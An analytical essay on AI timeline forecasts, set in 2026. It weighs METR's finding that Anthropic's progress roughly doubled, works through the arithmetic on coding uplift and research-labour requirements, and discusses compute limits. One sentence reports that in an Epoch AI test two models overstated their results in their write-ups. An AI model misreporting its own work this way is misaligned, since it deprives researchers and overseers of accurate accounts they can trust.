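In December 2025 the director of the AI Futures Project, its most bullish forecaster, gave late 2029 as his median date for an Automated Coder, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. New models had kept to the fast trend of the previous two years, so the director shortened his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The director was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

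A simplified example shows which change mattered more. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours:

- three-year requirement, doubling every 5.5 months: 12.6 doublings, or 69 months
- three-year requirement, doubling every 4 months: 50 months
- one-year requirement, doubling every 4 months: 11 doublings, or 44 months

The faster trend shortens the forecast by 19 months and the lower requirement by only 6. That is reassuring, because METR measures the trend, while the forecasters guessed the requirement.

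By August they had decided that time horizons were a poor basis for the forecast, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They gave most weight instead to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. The director's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20:

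- growth needed: (20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19-fold
- doublings: log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2
- time: 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028

This result depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. Staff at Anthropic put theirs at 4 in an April survey. An experiment by METR found only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

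In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt was sceptical of the survey and wanted Anthropic to disclose what it had asked and how long people had spent answering. He would have radically shortened his timelines if he had believed the 4x figure.

The August update also accounted for the time it takes to train a new model before a company can benefit from better methods, which makes very sudden acceleration less likely. Overall, the forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

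### A doubling at one company

The November update was much larger, mainly because of a single investigation. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

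METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make it 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also took 1.7 from the report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the director had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

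They used several methods to check the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
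| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use overlapping data from one company. If the index scores or the staff's answers are misleading, the error affects several of the forecast dates at once.

The forecasters' own model should also have made them more cautious. Even the director's version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Suppose one takes the 4% seriously, and a report like METR's had an 80% chance of appearing if the speed-up was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The probability that it is real is then

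(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.032 / 0.128 = 25%

Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model had been wrong. That is reasonable if they never trusted the model's 4% figure, but then its February 2027 date doesn't deserve much trust either.

Outsiders can't settle the matter by examining the evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

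### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

Let s be the yearly progress from better software and c the yearly progress from more training compute, both measured in logarithms so that they add up. Progress used to be s + c. If it doubles while c stays the same, software has to supply

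2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

If c equals s, software progress must triple, and if c is half of s, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiment compute matter equally,

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

so tripling software progress with the same experiment compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and puts the requirement at 4 to 9 times. She raises it to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff reported a speed-up of 12.

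Cotra finds this agreement striking. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli finds the labour figures implausible. He calculates that if AI made every researcher even 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts that its staff would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question for *Research acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this corresponds to researchers working only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

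His comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant. The OpenAI answers measure what newer models add compared with GPT-5.2, not compared with no AI. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too wide for this to explain fully.

Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute is stronger. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied, the formula above would require a 4.5-fold increase in labour instead of a 9-fold one. AI would still have contributed a great deal, but a forecaster shouldn't then credit it with 80% of the acceleration.

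Another explanation hardly involves AI researchers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend showed no such change then, but it showed a very similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI has found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models on several measures.

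This would explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. If AI assistance were the main cause, we would expect some acceleration at OpenAI too, since it also uses AI heavily in its research. Anthropic might use AI better, but we can't tell from the public evidence. The cause matters for forecasts because a late switch to reasoning models can happen only once, whereas a speed-up from AI could lead to further speed-ups.

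### Whether new ideas are needed

Forecasters disagree about dates because they disagree about what further progress requires. One view is that existing methods and more compute are enough. The simplest calculation in the November update assumes nothing more. It extends the recent improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration, and still reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Legg's forecast also rests mainly on growth in compute and data.

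The weakness of this view is that the recent pace may depend on a temporary supply of compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written early in 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable part of the budget. A company that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that share fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double. The post still suggests a median of three years to AGI, despite the expected slowdown.

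Others think today's AI is missing something. Sutskever told Patel that the field has returned to an age of research. Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an adequate model of the physical world, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that takes a different approach. Sutton complains that models don't learn from their own experience.

The history gives only weak support to the claim, often made by people who hold this view, that new ideas take decades. The convolutional network and LSTM came into wide use late largely because they needed faster computers, which now exist. The transformer led to GPT-3 in three years. If the missing idea resembles the transformer, it could come into wide use quickly once someone publishes it, although nobody can say when that will be. It may also already be in the backlog.

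DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a demanding test of originality for AI, which is whether a system trained only on the knowledge of 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*, that he nonetheless expected AGI within two to three years.

Tadepalli says that even if AI automates AI research, it may lack the data to master fields where success is harder to measure. METR's findings concern progress towards automated AI research, so they are little help in judging the step from there to outperforming experts at everything.

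### Ideas from machines

If AI can supply the missing ideas, the time people needed to find them no longer matters much. Mathematics and theoretical computer science now provide strong evidence that AI can have important ideas. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Linear time means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network, and researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to the paper, which Scott Aaronson quotes in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work.

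However, an algorithm of this kind is much easier to check than a new way of training models. A proof is right or wrong, and checking it takes little compute. To find out whether a training method works, a company has to train a model with it, and a small test may give the wrong answer.

In tests on AI research itself, models have done much worse. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent. A test like this stops working once the answer is in the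 training data, which may happen within months.

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and conclude that AI could "not yet" take over. In further results that Epoch AI published in November, no model met the standard it expects of employees on any of the tasks. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings.

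The companies' own accounts are mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI helped with many parts of the work without changing the overall pace. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

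Tadepalli sees DeepMind's recovery as evidence against the third view. DeepMind's models had fallen well behind by the spring of 2026 and were competitive again by November, although its research appeared less automated than Anthropic's. If AI assistance were now decisive, the company using it most should have pulled further ahead. It may have done so with unreleased models, but the public results don't show it.

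OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. At Anthropic, METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

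Scientists in other fields seem to divide the work similarly. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, scientists often asked the model what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI. Their sample consists of people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so it can't show how scientists in general work.

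So far, AI contributes more labour than judgement to AI research. That could still increase the supply of working ideas, because much of the backlog is untested only for lack of someone willing to try it. A coding agent could have programmed backpropagation for Hinton's reluctant group in minutes, even though most experts expected the method to fail. An AI with no original ideas could work through thousands of old papers this way, if each test took little enough compute.

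### Waiting for compute

Automated research could stall because of the compute needed to test ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain in pretraining efficiency came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose advantages grow with compute. If the next important ideas are similar, a small experiment may show almost no benefit. A million automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could have the right idea, test it at the scale their chips allow, and discard it.

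Forethought describes this as a series of pools of ideas, each of which opens when compute reaches a certain level. If compute stops growing, researchers can only search more thoroughly in the pools already open. Forethought's figures imply that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute needed for a given result would have halved every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the progress in this scenario would have come from the switch to the transformer.

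Reasoning models probably depend on scale too, since training a model on its own correct answers fails when it almost never produces one. But nobody has measured this dependence as cleanly as they have for pretraining, and Forethought calls it deeply uncertain.

One good reply is that past pools of ideas may be a poor guide to later ones. The largest training runs have reached a scale at which hardly anyone has had time to look for new methods, and researchers may find a great deal there without any more chips. They may also find very little, so this reply mainly makes the forecast less certain.

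Anthropic's recent progress offers another reply. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, extra research labour can't be nearly useless without that faster growth. This counts against the most extreme version of the compute limit. But Anthropic's training compute was still growing, so the company could keep opening new pools of ideas, and its experience doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply. METR did not see any significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

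Davidson, now at Forethought, thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before METR's report, but "far from inevitable". In such an explosion, AI would keep speeding up its own improvement. He thinks compute might limit the speed-up to several times the present pace, which would still be very fast. Automating research could bring forward many discoveries even if progress didn't keep accelerating afterwards.

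### If compute growth slows

Companies may stop increasing compute because investors lose patience, because they can't get enough chips or electricity, or because governments limit training runs. A rough calculation shows how much this could change a forecast. Suppose AGI is two years away at the old pace, with training compute growing 4.1-fold a year and better methods halving the compute needed every 8 months. In powers of ten, compute adds 0.61 a year and methods add 0.45, so two years bring 2.13. If compute then stops growing, methods have to cover the whole distance:

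| Pace of research | Methods keep halving the compute needed every 8 months | Methods slow to a halving every 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 4.7 years | 7.7 years |
| Three times as fast, thanks to AI | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |

In the first row, a halt in compute growth more than doubles the wait, and nearly quadruples it if the gains depend on scale. The second row shows why people who expect AI to automate research worry less about compute. But the factor of three is an assumption, and it may be hard to sustain when compute for experiments has also stopped growing. The calculation also assumes that more effective compute leads to AGI. People who think an essential idea is missing would reject that assumption.

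The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. A halt in 2029 would hardly affect a forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027, because most of the chips needed would already be running. It would greatly affect a forecast of AGI in the mid-2030s that assumes another seven or eight years of growth. If automated research turns out to need ever larger experiments, the earlier forecast would depend more on continued growth, as the later one does, because AI would reach the limits of its chips sooner and then have to wait for new ones.
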